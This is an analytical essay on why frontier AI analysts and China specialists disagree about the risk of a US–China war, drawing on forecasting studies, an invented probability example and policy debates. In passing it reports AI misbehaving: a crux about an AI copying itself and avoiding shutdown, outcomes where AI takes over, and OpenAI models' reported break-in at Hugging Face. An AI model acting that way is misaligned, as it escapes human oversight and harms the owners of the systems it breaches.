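- Frontier AI analysts and China specialists each lack knowledge that the other group has.
- That knowledge bears on the risk of war.
- People who acquired it would revise their estimates.

If all three claims are true, the separation between the fields causes much of their disagreement about war. The claim that people would revise their estimates is the weakest. In the closest experiment so far, sceptics and worried experts spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments about AI and hardly changed their estimates.

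### What each group doesn't know

Each field has made mistakes that the other could have corrected, such as the belief in San Francisco that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chips. But foreign-policy experts may take AGI more seriously than AI analysts assume. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Some 58 percent expected AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at any cognitive task, by 2036. Seventy percent thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within the decade.

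These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and many of the respondents were probably not China specialists. Still, a China specialist who talks to many strategists will have met someone outside AI who expects AGI soon. The Atlantic Council could usefully check whether the respondents who expect AGI are also more likely to expect a war.

Both groups also lack some relevant knowledge. Nobody, perhaps not even Xi, knows how he would react to news that an American lab was months away from a decisive strategic advantage. An OpenAI paper on international security compares the present to the first years of the Cold War, when adjusting to new weapons took decades and required new academic disciplines. If that comparison is right, introducing the two groups to each other would be only a first step toward developing the missing knowledge.

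### Whether the knowledge helps to predict war

Knowing a region well improves some forecasts more than others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, checked long-range predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to state borders. A war over Taiwan resembles both in some ways, so it's hard to say how much of an advantage China specialists should have in predicting one.

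Organizations with expertise on China also disagree about Taiwan. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, left China and Taiwan out of its top risks for 2026 because it expected a meeting between Trump and Xi to keep tensions down. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy put the Taiwan Strait first on its list for the same year.

AI experts have a somewhat better record on their own subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions ranging from test scores to human extinction. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI then did much better on four benchmarks than most of them expected. Domain experts had given those results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. But participants' accuracy on short-run questions had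 no clear relationship to how much long-run risk they expected, so being right about the speed of AI progress is little reason to trust an analyst's view of its consequences.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI analyst and a China specialist each estimate the chance of a US–China war over some fixed period. Let T be the arrival by 2035 of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies and armies about as much as industrialisation did. The numbers in this example are made up.

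The analyst thinks T has an 80 percent chance of happening. War has a 25 percent chance if it does and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall estimate is

P(war) = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 22%.

The specialist gives T a 10 percent chance, and puts the risk of war at 12 percent with T and 10 percent without it:

P(war) = 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 10.2%.

The table shows what happens to each estimate when its owner adopts the other person's figures.

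| | Own figures | Adopts only the other's P(T) | Adopts only the other's P(war given T) | Adopts both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI analyst | 22% | 11.5% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| China specialist | 10.2% | 11.6% | 11.5% | 22% |

The specialist barely moves after accepting either of the analyst's figures, while the analyst's estimate falls by almost half after accepting either of the specialist's. This happens because they agree about the risk without T, so they differ only over the risk that AI adds:

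added risk = P(T) × (P(war given T) − 0.1).

That is 0.8 × 0.15, or 12 percentage points, for the analyst and 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 points, for the specialist. A product of two numbers between zero and one is large only if both are large, so the specialist has to raise both to get near 22 percent, while the analyst can lose most of the 12 points by lowering just one.

A China specialist could therefore take a course on AI progress, become convinced that T is likely, and still give nearly the same estimate of the risk of war. Someone who saw only that estimate would wrongly conclude that the course had not changed the specialist's mind about AI. The remaining gap of 10.4 points would come entirely from P(war given T).

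If P(war given T) is a question for China studies, the two could close that gap by sharing knowledge. The analyst should adopt 12 percent, and both would end up at 11.6 percent. The separation between the fields would then explain the whole disagreement. But P(war given T) also depends on what AI could do to missile defences or computer networks, which makes it the sort of hybrid question Ballantyne had in mind. The analyst therefore has no obvious reason to defer.

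News about AI could even widen the gap between the analyst's and the specialist's estimates. If they learned for certain that T was coming, the analyst would move to 25 percent and the specialist to 12. If they learned that it wasn't coming, both would move to 10.

Economists and AI experts offer a parallel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that 69 leading economists gave an average chance of 61 percent that AI progress would be moderate or rapid by 2030, and 52 AI experts gave 62 percent. Moderate progress already meant AI that could do five-day coding tasks and help run laboratories. Yet the economists expected growth to stay near its usual rate. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, the median economist forecast annual growth of 3.5 percent in 2050, compared with 2.5 percent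 without that assumption.

Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mostly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast it would arrive. If disagreement about war is similar, teaching China specialists about the pace of AI would leave most of it in place.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

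In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would reduce disagreement on another AI question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years in which either fewer than a million people remained or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent.

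The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers will be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best 33. The sceptics also read essays on the case for worry, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

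| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, nearly all of it because the worried group's median fell. Debate explains little of that change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability to outcomes in which AI takes over without causing a catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

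Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap either. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and each group described its opponents' case much as the opponents did. The two groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. In the invented example's terms, they had almost the same P(T), but with a deadline of 2100 instead of 2035.

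The worried participants and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people and what would happen then. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would be very hard, that people would probably control AI as they had controlled other dangerous technologies, and that long theoretical arguments deserved little weight without real examples. The worried group reasoned from the example of the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer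 would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average.

### How far this carries over to war

China specialists have more room to revise their estimates than the sceptics did. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there's more than a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because a one in ten chance of 1 percent already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent. A specialist who puts the risk of war at 10 percent can consistently think there's an even chance of later raising it to near 20 percent.

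The sceptics were also hard to persuade, because the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly and the sceptics had already heard many of the arguments in the 2022 tournament. A China specialist who has never looked closely at AI might learn more in the first ten hours than the sceptics did in 80.

The sceptics were mostly generalists, too, so they didn't have a body of specialist knowledge to offer in return. A China specialist, by contrast, could tell an AI analyst how the Party handles bad news or what the army has been practising, and some of that would be new and easy to check. A discussion between them would probably correct more factual errors than the one in 2023 did.

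On the other hand, a war over AGI is like an AI catastrophe in that it has no precedent and the argument for expecting it has many steps. People who distrust that kind of argument won't necessarily trust it after learning how labs train models. The experiment also suggests that peers matter. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Silos could therefore sustain the disagreement even after everyone has heard the arguments, because each group waits for its own members to change their minds.

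No one seems to have run the same experiment on war between the United States and China. Three newer studies give some idea of what the result might be.

The audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026 changed their views much more than the sceptics had. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk, answered a moderator's objections and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the event. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

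Most China specialists are presumably closer to the newcomers than to the experts, so a good talk about AI might well move them. But the audience chose to attend, the speaker helped to run the survey, and people filled in the second form soon after the talk. Newcomers might have moved just as far in the other direction after hearing a persuasive sceptic. A change like this is a poor measure of what they would believe if they knew the subject well.

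Biosecurity is a better example of specialists whose estimates depended on a fact about AI. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked a panel to forecast how language models would affect biological risks. The panel had 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Most of the experts thought AI would not reach a certain capability level until after 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. The panel forecast that reaching this level could raise the risk two to five times.

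These experts already accepted that better AI would make their subject more dangerous, so they only had to learn how good AI was. The China specialist in the invented example doesn't accept this, so their estimate moves by 1.4 points after they learn the same kind of thing. To find out whether real China specialists are more like these experts or the invented one, an organiser could ask them for P(war given T) before teaching them anything about AI. If they already give a high figure, a briefing on AI progress could change their estimates a lot.

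Views can also converge without organised debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of asking the same people the same question nine months apart. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. AI experts went from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. This is probably because AI improved a great deal in those nine months and the superforecasters had more catching up to do. Two months of argument in 2023 changed the sceptics' views less, although the question then was about catastrophe rather than impact.

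### Other explanations

Different starting assumptions about technology are probably the main alternative to ignorance as an explanation for the disagreement. A historian of China has read about many inventions that took decades to change anything, and about leaders who survived shocks that outsiders thought would finish them. An AI analyst has watched one trend beat expectations year after year, so the two can read the same METR graph and expect different things. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute partly because experts disagreed about what measurements of AI's research abilities implied.

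*Why They Disagree* (2025), which broke down arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises, offers some support for this explanation. On existential risk, about 37 percent of the points of disagreement were about cause and effect and 19 percent were about facts, even though facts made up 39 percent of the premises overall. Podcast guests aren't a sample of either field, and the arguments weren't about Taiwan. But if the war debate is similar, exchanging facts would settle less than people hope.

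It's hard to separate assumptions from expertise completely, because people get many of their assumptions from what they have studied. One way to test how much each matters is to look at people who know both subjects. If the lack of shared expertise causes most of the disagreement, these people should agree with one another more than AI analysts and China specialists do. They don't seem to agree much about Chinese AI. Jeffrey Ding mostly stresses its weaknesses, while CSET's Chinese-reading researchers stress how hard China is pursuing AGI. Neither has published an estimate of the risk of war, so the test can't yet be applied to that question.

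Different definitions explain some of the apparent gap, and they are the easiest part to fix. In December 2025 the crowd at the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1 percent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. If that six-month risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance over the whole decade would be about 18 percent. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore seem to disagree sharply because one was thinking about the next six months and the other about the next ten years.

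Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar effect. When they asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Changing only the event narrowed the gap much less, with medians of 1 percent and 32 percent for a disaster that killed more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100. The length of the period seems to have mattered a lot, since the sceptics expected many of the same dangers but much later. China specialists who think about the next few years and AI analysts who think about the 2030s may disagree less than their published views suggest.

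Selection is harder to rule out. People who already think AI will change everything are more likely to go into AI policy, and staying there then helps their careers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Reading about safety may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it. If worry mostly comes first, a China specialist who did the same reading might not become any more worried. At the Harvard event, people who had read a lot about the risk beforehand were no more worried at the start than those who had read little. That counts slightly against selection, although everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

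The best way to tell whether the fields shape people's views or attract people who already hold them would be to survey graduate students about AI and war before they choose a field, then again five years later. If the future AI analysts and China specialists already disagreed in the first survey, their fields didn't cause that part of the gap. If their views diverged only later, the cause was probably what they read and whom they talked to.

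Funders mostly affect estimates through whom they hire, but they may also affect the research on why people disagree. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 experiment and for Karger and Kuusela's study, and its staff recommended some of the experiment's worried participants and some of the sceptics' reading. There's little sign that this biased the experiment's results, because a funder worried about AI would presumably have wanted the sceptics to be persuaded. But the funding may have affected which disagreements researchers study. They have spent years measuring how experts differ over extinction and economic growth, and hardly any time on how AI analysts and China specialists differ over war.

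## Has the bridging work narrowed the disagreement?

Bridging work is the translation, research, dialogue and journalism that carry knowledge between frontier AI analysts and China specialists. It could bring the two groups to agree on facts about Chinese AI, on which questions matter, on the probability of war, or on what governments should do. Agreement of one kind doesn't guarantee the others. For example, two analysts could agree on every fact about DeepSeek and still disagree about how likely war is, or they could support the same treaty for opposite reasons.

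The two groups have moved closer on some facts and much closer on which questions deserve study. Nobody seems to have measured whether their probability estimates have changed. Analysts still disagree widely about policy, though mostly not by field. Events seem to have changed more minds than translations and reports have.

### Facts about Chinese AI

By mid-2026, people from both fields were describing Chinese AI in much the same way. In June, Kyle Chan said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Chan meant that they take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices, but few share the American focus on AGI. Dean Ball had said something similar from the AI side six months earlier. A reader who had spent a lot of time in China commented on a post in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional,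 thanking Ball for confirming a view the reader had held almost alone.

Others gave similar accounts. A panel on AGI risk convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race, because China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. In the Carnegie paper *Embodied AI*, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) argue that Beijing expects dominance in AI to come from machines that can act on their own in the physical world.

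But the view the two groups came to share, that China isn't AGI-pilled, may be too simple. In September 2026 Thompson wrote that certainty about this "is weakening", partly because of the leak of Liang Wenfeng's remarks to investors and partly because of a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own self-improvement without people. Thompson's link for those papers leads to a post by Chan, who had called China "not AGI-pilled" in June but was also circulating evidence that complicates the claim.

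Thompson spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen experts on China and AI, and they disagreed. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at Carnegie, said that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries. In Sheehan's view, Americans judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer, while China's leaders look at new evidence without having AGI in mind as the conclusion. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said that Chinese companies are more interested in AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe. He noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal, and that other labs have talked on earnings calls about trying to unleash self-improvement.

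Sheehan and Chorzempa could both be right, since Sheehan was talking mainly about political leaders and Chorzempa about companies. Chan and Chorzempa disagree more directly. Chan accepts that some Chinese founders talk about AGI but says it mostly isn't their overriding goal. Both know Chinese technology well, so a lack of shared expertise doesn't explain this difference well. They probably differ in how much weight they give to what founders say, compared with what their companies sell.

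Zilan Qian's account, which Thompson quotes, suggests that the choice between AGI and practical uses is partly false. She writes that Chinese researchers tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly from machines that learn in the physical world, while Americans tend to imagine software rapidly improving itself. China has a strong robotics supply chain and too few chips, and America has the reverse, so each expects AGI to come from what it already has. If Qian is right, Americans can't conclude from a Chinese lab's investment in robots that it has no interest in AGI. She also warns that neither country is well placed to recognise what the other is building, which could lead to false alarms as well as false reassurance.

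The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, reached a similar conclusion from Chinese policy documents. It argues that the Party treats frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as reinforcing each other, and that an August 2025 plan made AGI-linked targets part of national modernisation. This seriously challenges the view that Beijing cares only about adoption. But the usual Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, so the strength of the challenge depends on what the term means in each document.

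Thompson published the parts of the interviews that seemed most interesting, which favors striking opinions over cautious ones. The dozen experts may therefore agree more than they appear to in their quotations.

Agreement about chips is firmer. Chan thinks export controls are slowing Chinese labs in the near term by limiting their computing power. Alvin Graylin, who wants narrower controls, accepts in the Asia Society essay that restrictions on chipmaking have had a near-term effect on companies such as Huawei. In a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, Jordan Schneider estimated that the rest of the world has 10 to 13 times China's supply of computing power and will keep that advantage for about five years.

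Estimates of the lead in models are much less stable. Schneider said that since ChatGPT came out, the lead had gone from 18 months to nine, back up to 12 and then perhaps down to six. An analyst who learned the figure from a good source could be badly wrong a year later.

### Which questions matter

Lin and colleagues polled China experts in December 2025, and none of their 17 questions was about AI. Four months later, Johns Hopkins University held a day-long conference in Washington called "The China Debate We're Not Having". Two of the four parts of the recordings were about AI, including Sinica Podcast's *The AI Race Reconsidered* (2026). A survey and a conference are only loosely comparable, but AI has clearly become a normal subject at a meeting about China.

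Some of this attention is sceptical. Henry Farrell, who moderated the last session, said he had never expected ideas from the science fiction he read in the 1980s and 1990s to become central to the American debate about AI. People who think like Farrell may study AGI mainly to find out why Americans believe in it. Such research is still useful for judging the risk of war, because officials' beliefs can cause a war even if those beliefs are false.

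Security specialists have taken up the AI analysts' question more directly. RAND and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, commissioned papers from experts in AI, international relations and national security for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They don't list China studies among those fields. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Schneider asked a former Pentagon official and the defence editor of *The Economist* whether developing AGI makes a pre-emptive strike on the United States more likely. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if current trends hold, but that this is not a given. That is much closer to the AI analysts' view than O'Shaughnessy's 2023 warning about hype.

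There is movement in the other direction too, such as the series about China that the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution made in 2026. The notes to its episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* list Sheehan's annotated version of a speech by Xi and Concordia AI's report on Chinese AI safety. They also list AI 2027, with a comment that such scenarios help to bring about the race they describe.

Three analyses from 2026 draw on both fields, but they differ in how much attention they give to war.

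*Superpowers and AGI* comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its author, Jacob Stokes, works on Indo-Pacific security and was a national security official under Obama. Stokes assumes AGI arrives and asks how it could shift power between Washington and Beijing. He accepts the China specialists' point that AGI isn't Beijing's guiding aim, but warns that a race for it could still raise the risk of military conflict.

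The report discusses what a country might do if its rival were about to get AGI first. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) lists sabotage, cyberattack and bombing data centres among the options. Stokes thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on a French technology site, quotes him calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He still wants the government to plan for them.

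Writers on AI safety and security had already discussed sabotage and strikes on data centres, so Stokes was taking up one of the AI field's own war scenarios. Here the two fields clearly moved closer on which questions matter, but that may not make war less likely. The *South China Morning Post* reported the proposal, and a Chinese official who read that a former White House official wanted to plan for strikes on Chinese data centres could reasonably conclude that China should disperse them or prepare to retaliate.

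Graylin's Asia Society essay is mostly about economic competition, but it also considers an attack. Graylin writes that American military approval of a new AI model can take more than 12 months, so a lead of weeks or months could vanish before the armed forces could use it. A country could avoid the delay by using the model untested in an all-out surprise attack, but Graylin expects the response to devastate both sides.

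This is a good reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive. It is weaker evidence that nobody would act on such a lead, because approval rules are made for peacetime and a frightened government could suspend them. Graylin calls direct conflict unlikely but lists military escalation among AI's biggest risks.

In the Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan explains how scarce chips and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete on efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines. Chan worries that America could make "a giant, risky bet on AGI" while neglecting other uses of AI. The article doesn't discuss the risk of war.

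| | Drawn from AI analysis | Drawn from China studies | Treatment of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | AGI could shift power between states; data centres could become targets | AGI isn't Beijing's guiding aim | A race could raise the risk; no probability |
| Asia Society | Gaps between models, their prices and how widely people use them | How Chinese AI companies compete and answer to the state | Direct conflict unlikely; no probability |
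| Brookings | Efficiency, open models and spending on data centres | Beijing's industrial policy | None |

Schneider knows both subjects and seems to side with the China specialists on what could start a war. According to the notes for *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race* (December 2025), an episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, he thinks domestic politics drives the risk of an invasion of Taiwan more than AGI does. The notes summarize his view rather than quote him, so it's unclear how strongly he holds it or whether he meant politics in Beijing, Taipei or both. The view does fit the introduction to ChinaTalk's *PLA Purges*, an interview he conducted, which says the interview will explain why chips matter much less to Xi's thinking on Taiwan than most people assume.

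The view is also only a comparison. Two people could agree with Schneider even if one thinks politics accounts for 8 points of a 10 percent risk and the other thinks it accounts for 20 points of a 35 percent risk. The second would be far more worried about AI.

### Probabilities of war

No one seems to have published a survey of both groups on the probability of a US–China war, let alone repeated one to measure whether their estimates have converged. Writers describe the risk in words rather than numbers, and those who appear to disagree may be answering different questions.

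Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would struggle to deliver easy victories in a war between great powers, because enemies adapt and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make such wars hard to win quickly. If policymakers share this conclusion, the paper argues, preventive war over AGI "should be unlikely". Mazarr sounds more worried in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, noting that great powers have sometimes launched preventive wars when they feared subjugation.

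These two arguments are compatible, because one concerns leaders who doubt AGI would be decisive and the other concerns leaders who fear it would be. Sheehan told Thompson that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said it would be all over if America lost AI to China, so at least one senior American official doesn't seem to share the paper's conclusion. A reader could accept everything in the paper about warfare and still think the risk is considerable.

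Sheehan accepts that American labs are in a race with China that neither side can easily leave, but doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He says nuclear security specialists have a very hard time believing it could. In a passage that the Lowy Institute quotes, Dan Wang says that Silicon Valley's ideas about AI made more sense to him after he learned the term "decisive strategic advantage", but that he too remains sceptical because of what he knows about Chinese technology.

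Wang learned from the other field without coming to agree with it, much as the sceptics did in the eight-week experiment on AI catastrophe. He and Sheehan both understand the argument that leads AI analysts to worry about war, but they reject the same step in it. Translating more Chinese documents probably wouldn't settle whether they are right to reject it, because that step depends largely on what AI could do to nuclear forces and computer networks.

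A survey could measure whether the two groups' probability estimates are getting closer, but it would need to ask the same people each time. Suppose 50 AI analysts and 50 China specialists estimate the risk of war over the next ten years, and estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the organisers recruit new people for the second survey, chance could easily change the gap between the two groups' averages by up to about eight points. If they ask the same people, and their first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, chance would usually change the gap by less than four points.

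The AI analyst and the China specialist in the earlier invented example were about 12 points apart. If the gap between the groups were that wide and then halved, the second design would probably detect the change, but the first might well miss it.

### Policy

Graylin, Chan and several analysts at the think tank CNAS object to talk of an AI race, but they draw very different conclusions. Graylin wants to limit export controls to genuine military threats and weapons of mass destruction. Daniel Remler of CNAS thinks that arguing over who is ahead distracts from how dangerous Chinese systems are in absolute terms. *China's AI Rise* (2026), a collection of CNAS work, includes Remler's argument alongside calls to tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and to "go on offense" against Chinese AI developers.

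R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan on the Brookings podcast, has another objection. He thinks Americans mostly use the race to justify policies they already want, while in China it is a more genuine political and economic aim. That doesn't fit well with Graylin's picture of America racing toward AGI while China does something else.

They also disagree about how hard it would be to stop. Sheehan calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both slowed down. Graylin compares it to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will go after the stag if they trust the other to do the same. The two sides in a stag hunt mainly need reassurance, whereas those in a prisoner's dilemma also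 need a way to check on each other and punish cheating, because each has a reason to break its promise.

In Graylin's version of the stag hunt, the stag is superintelligence, which America is chasing alone while China catches hares. The comparison assumes that no country can build superintelligence by itself, but many AI analysts think one could. If they are right, America might succeed alone, and trust wouldn't be enough to stop anyone from trying.

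Some of the strongest supporters of an American lead haven't changed their views much either. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Dario Amodei still argues that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China specialists are the obvious people to help answer this.

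Almost everyone supports talking to Beijing. Graylin wants official channels on AI safety, and Stokes and Remler urged Donald Trump to discuss military AI with Xi. The glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could help such talks by giving both sides the same definitions. But people can easily support talks without taking a position on chips, the main point of disagreement.

Ideas can also move between fields in only one direction. Transformer describes how, after ChatGPT's release, American officials adopted the ideas that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to get it would dominate. It names CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, among the people who helped connect AI and government. On this account, China policy absorbed the AI field's assumptions, and more people in Washington came to agree. That agreement could make a race more dangerous if the assumptions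 are wrong.

### What has changed people's minds

Few people in either field have publicly recorded when and why they changed their minds. The table lists the clearest cases and also includes the Trump administration, because its reversal affects both groups' forecasts.

| Date | Who | What changed | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | A former ChinaTalk guest | Stopped expecting Chinese AI to lag for long | Translation of Liang's interview |
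| March 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | Called a January forecast of AI progress much too low | A new model's test results |
| April 2026 | The Trump administration | Began to restrict the release of powerful American models | Anthropic's Mythos model |
| July 2026 | Jordan Schneider | Lost confidence that AI companies would keep their models under control | OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face |
| By September 2026 | AI experts, according to Thompson | Became less certain that China isn't AGI-pilled | Liang's leaked remarks and Chinese research papers |

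None of these changes is about the probability of war, and only the first clearly resulted from a translation without a bigger event also contributing. The last depended on both a leak and translation, since most American analysts could use the leaked transcript only because journalists and translators put it into English. The sample is also biased, because people are more likely to announce that a dramatic event changed their mind than to mention an article that did so gradually.

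DeepSeek's rise surprised Elizabeth Economy and other China specialists even though Liang's interview was already available in English. The release of R1 gave people a reason to read the interview. Translations may therefore matter most when they are prepared in advance, so that people have something accurate to read once an event makes them curious.

The break-in quickly changed Schneider's mind, even though he had followed AI closely for years. He told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that a week earlier he would have expected the leading companies to shift staff and computing power toward safety whenever their models became too capable to control.

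He thinks Beijing could change its view just as suddenly. China's leaders still treat AI as a promising but ordinary technology, he said, partly because no Chinese model could yet hack other systems as well as Mythos. Xi praised open models in a speech that month, but he also asked for AI to be "safe and controllable", which would leave room to restrict those models later. Schneider compared such a change to the start of the Covid pandemic, when the government went quickly from denial to lockdown.

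Washington had already reversed itself on AI. Schneider said that someone who had read every White House email before April would have found no sign that this was about to happen. A China specialist with perfect access to Beijing's leaders could miss a similar reversal, because the leaders themselves might not know how they would react until a Chinese lab built such a model.
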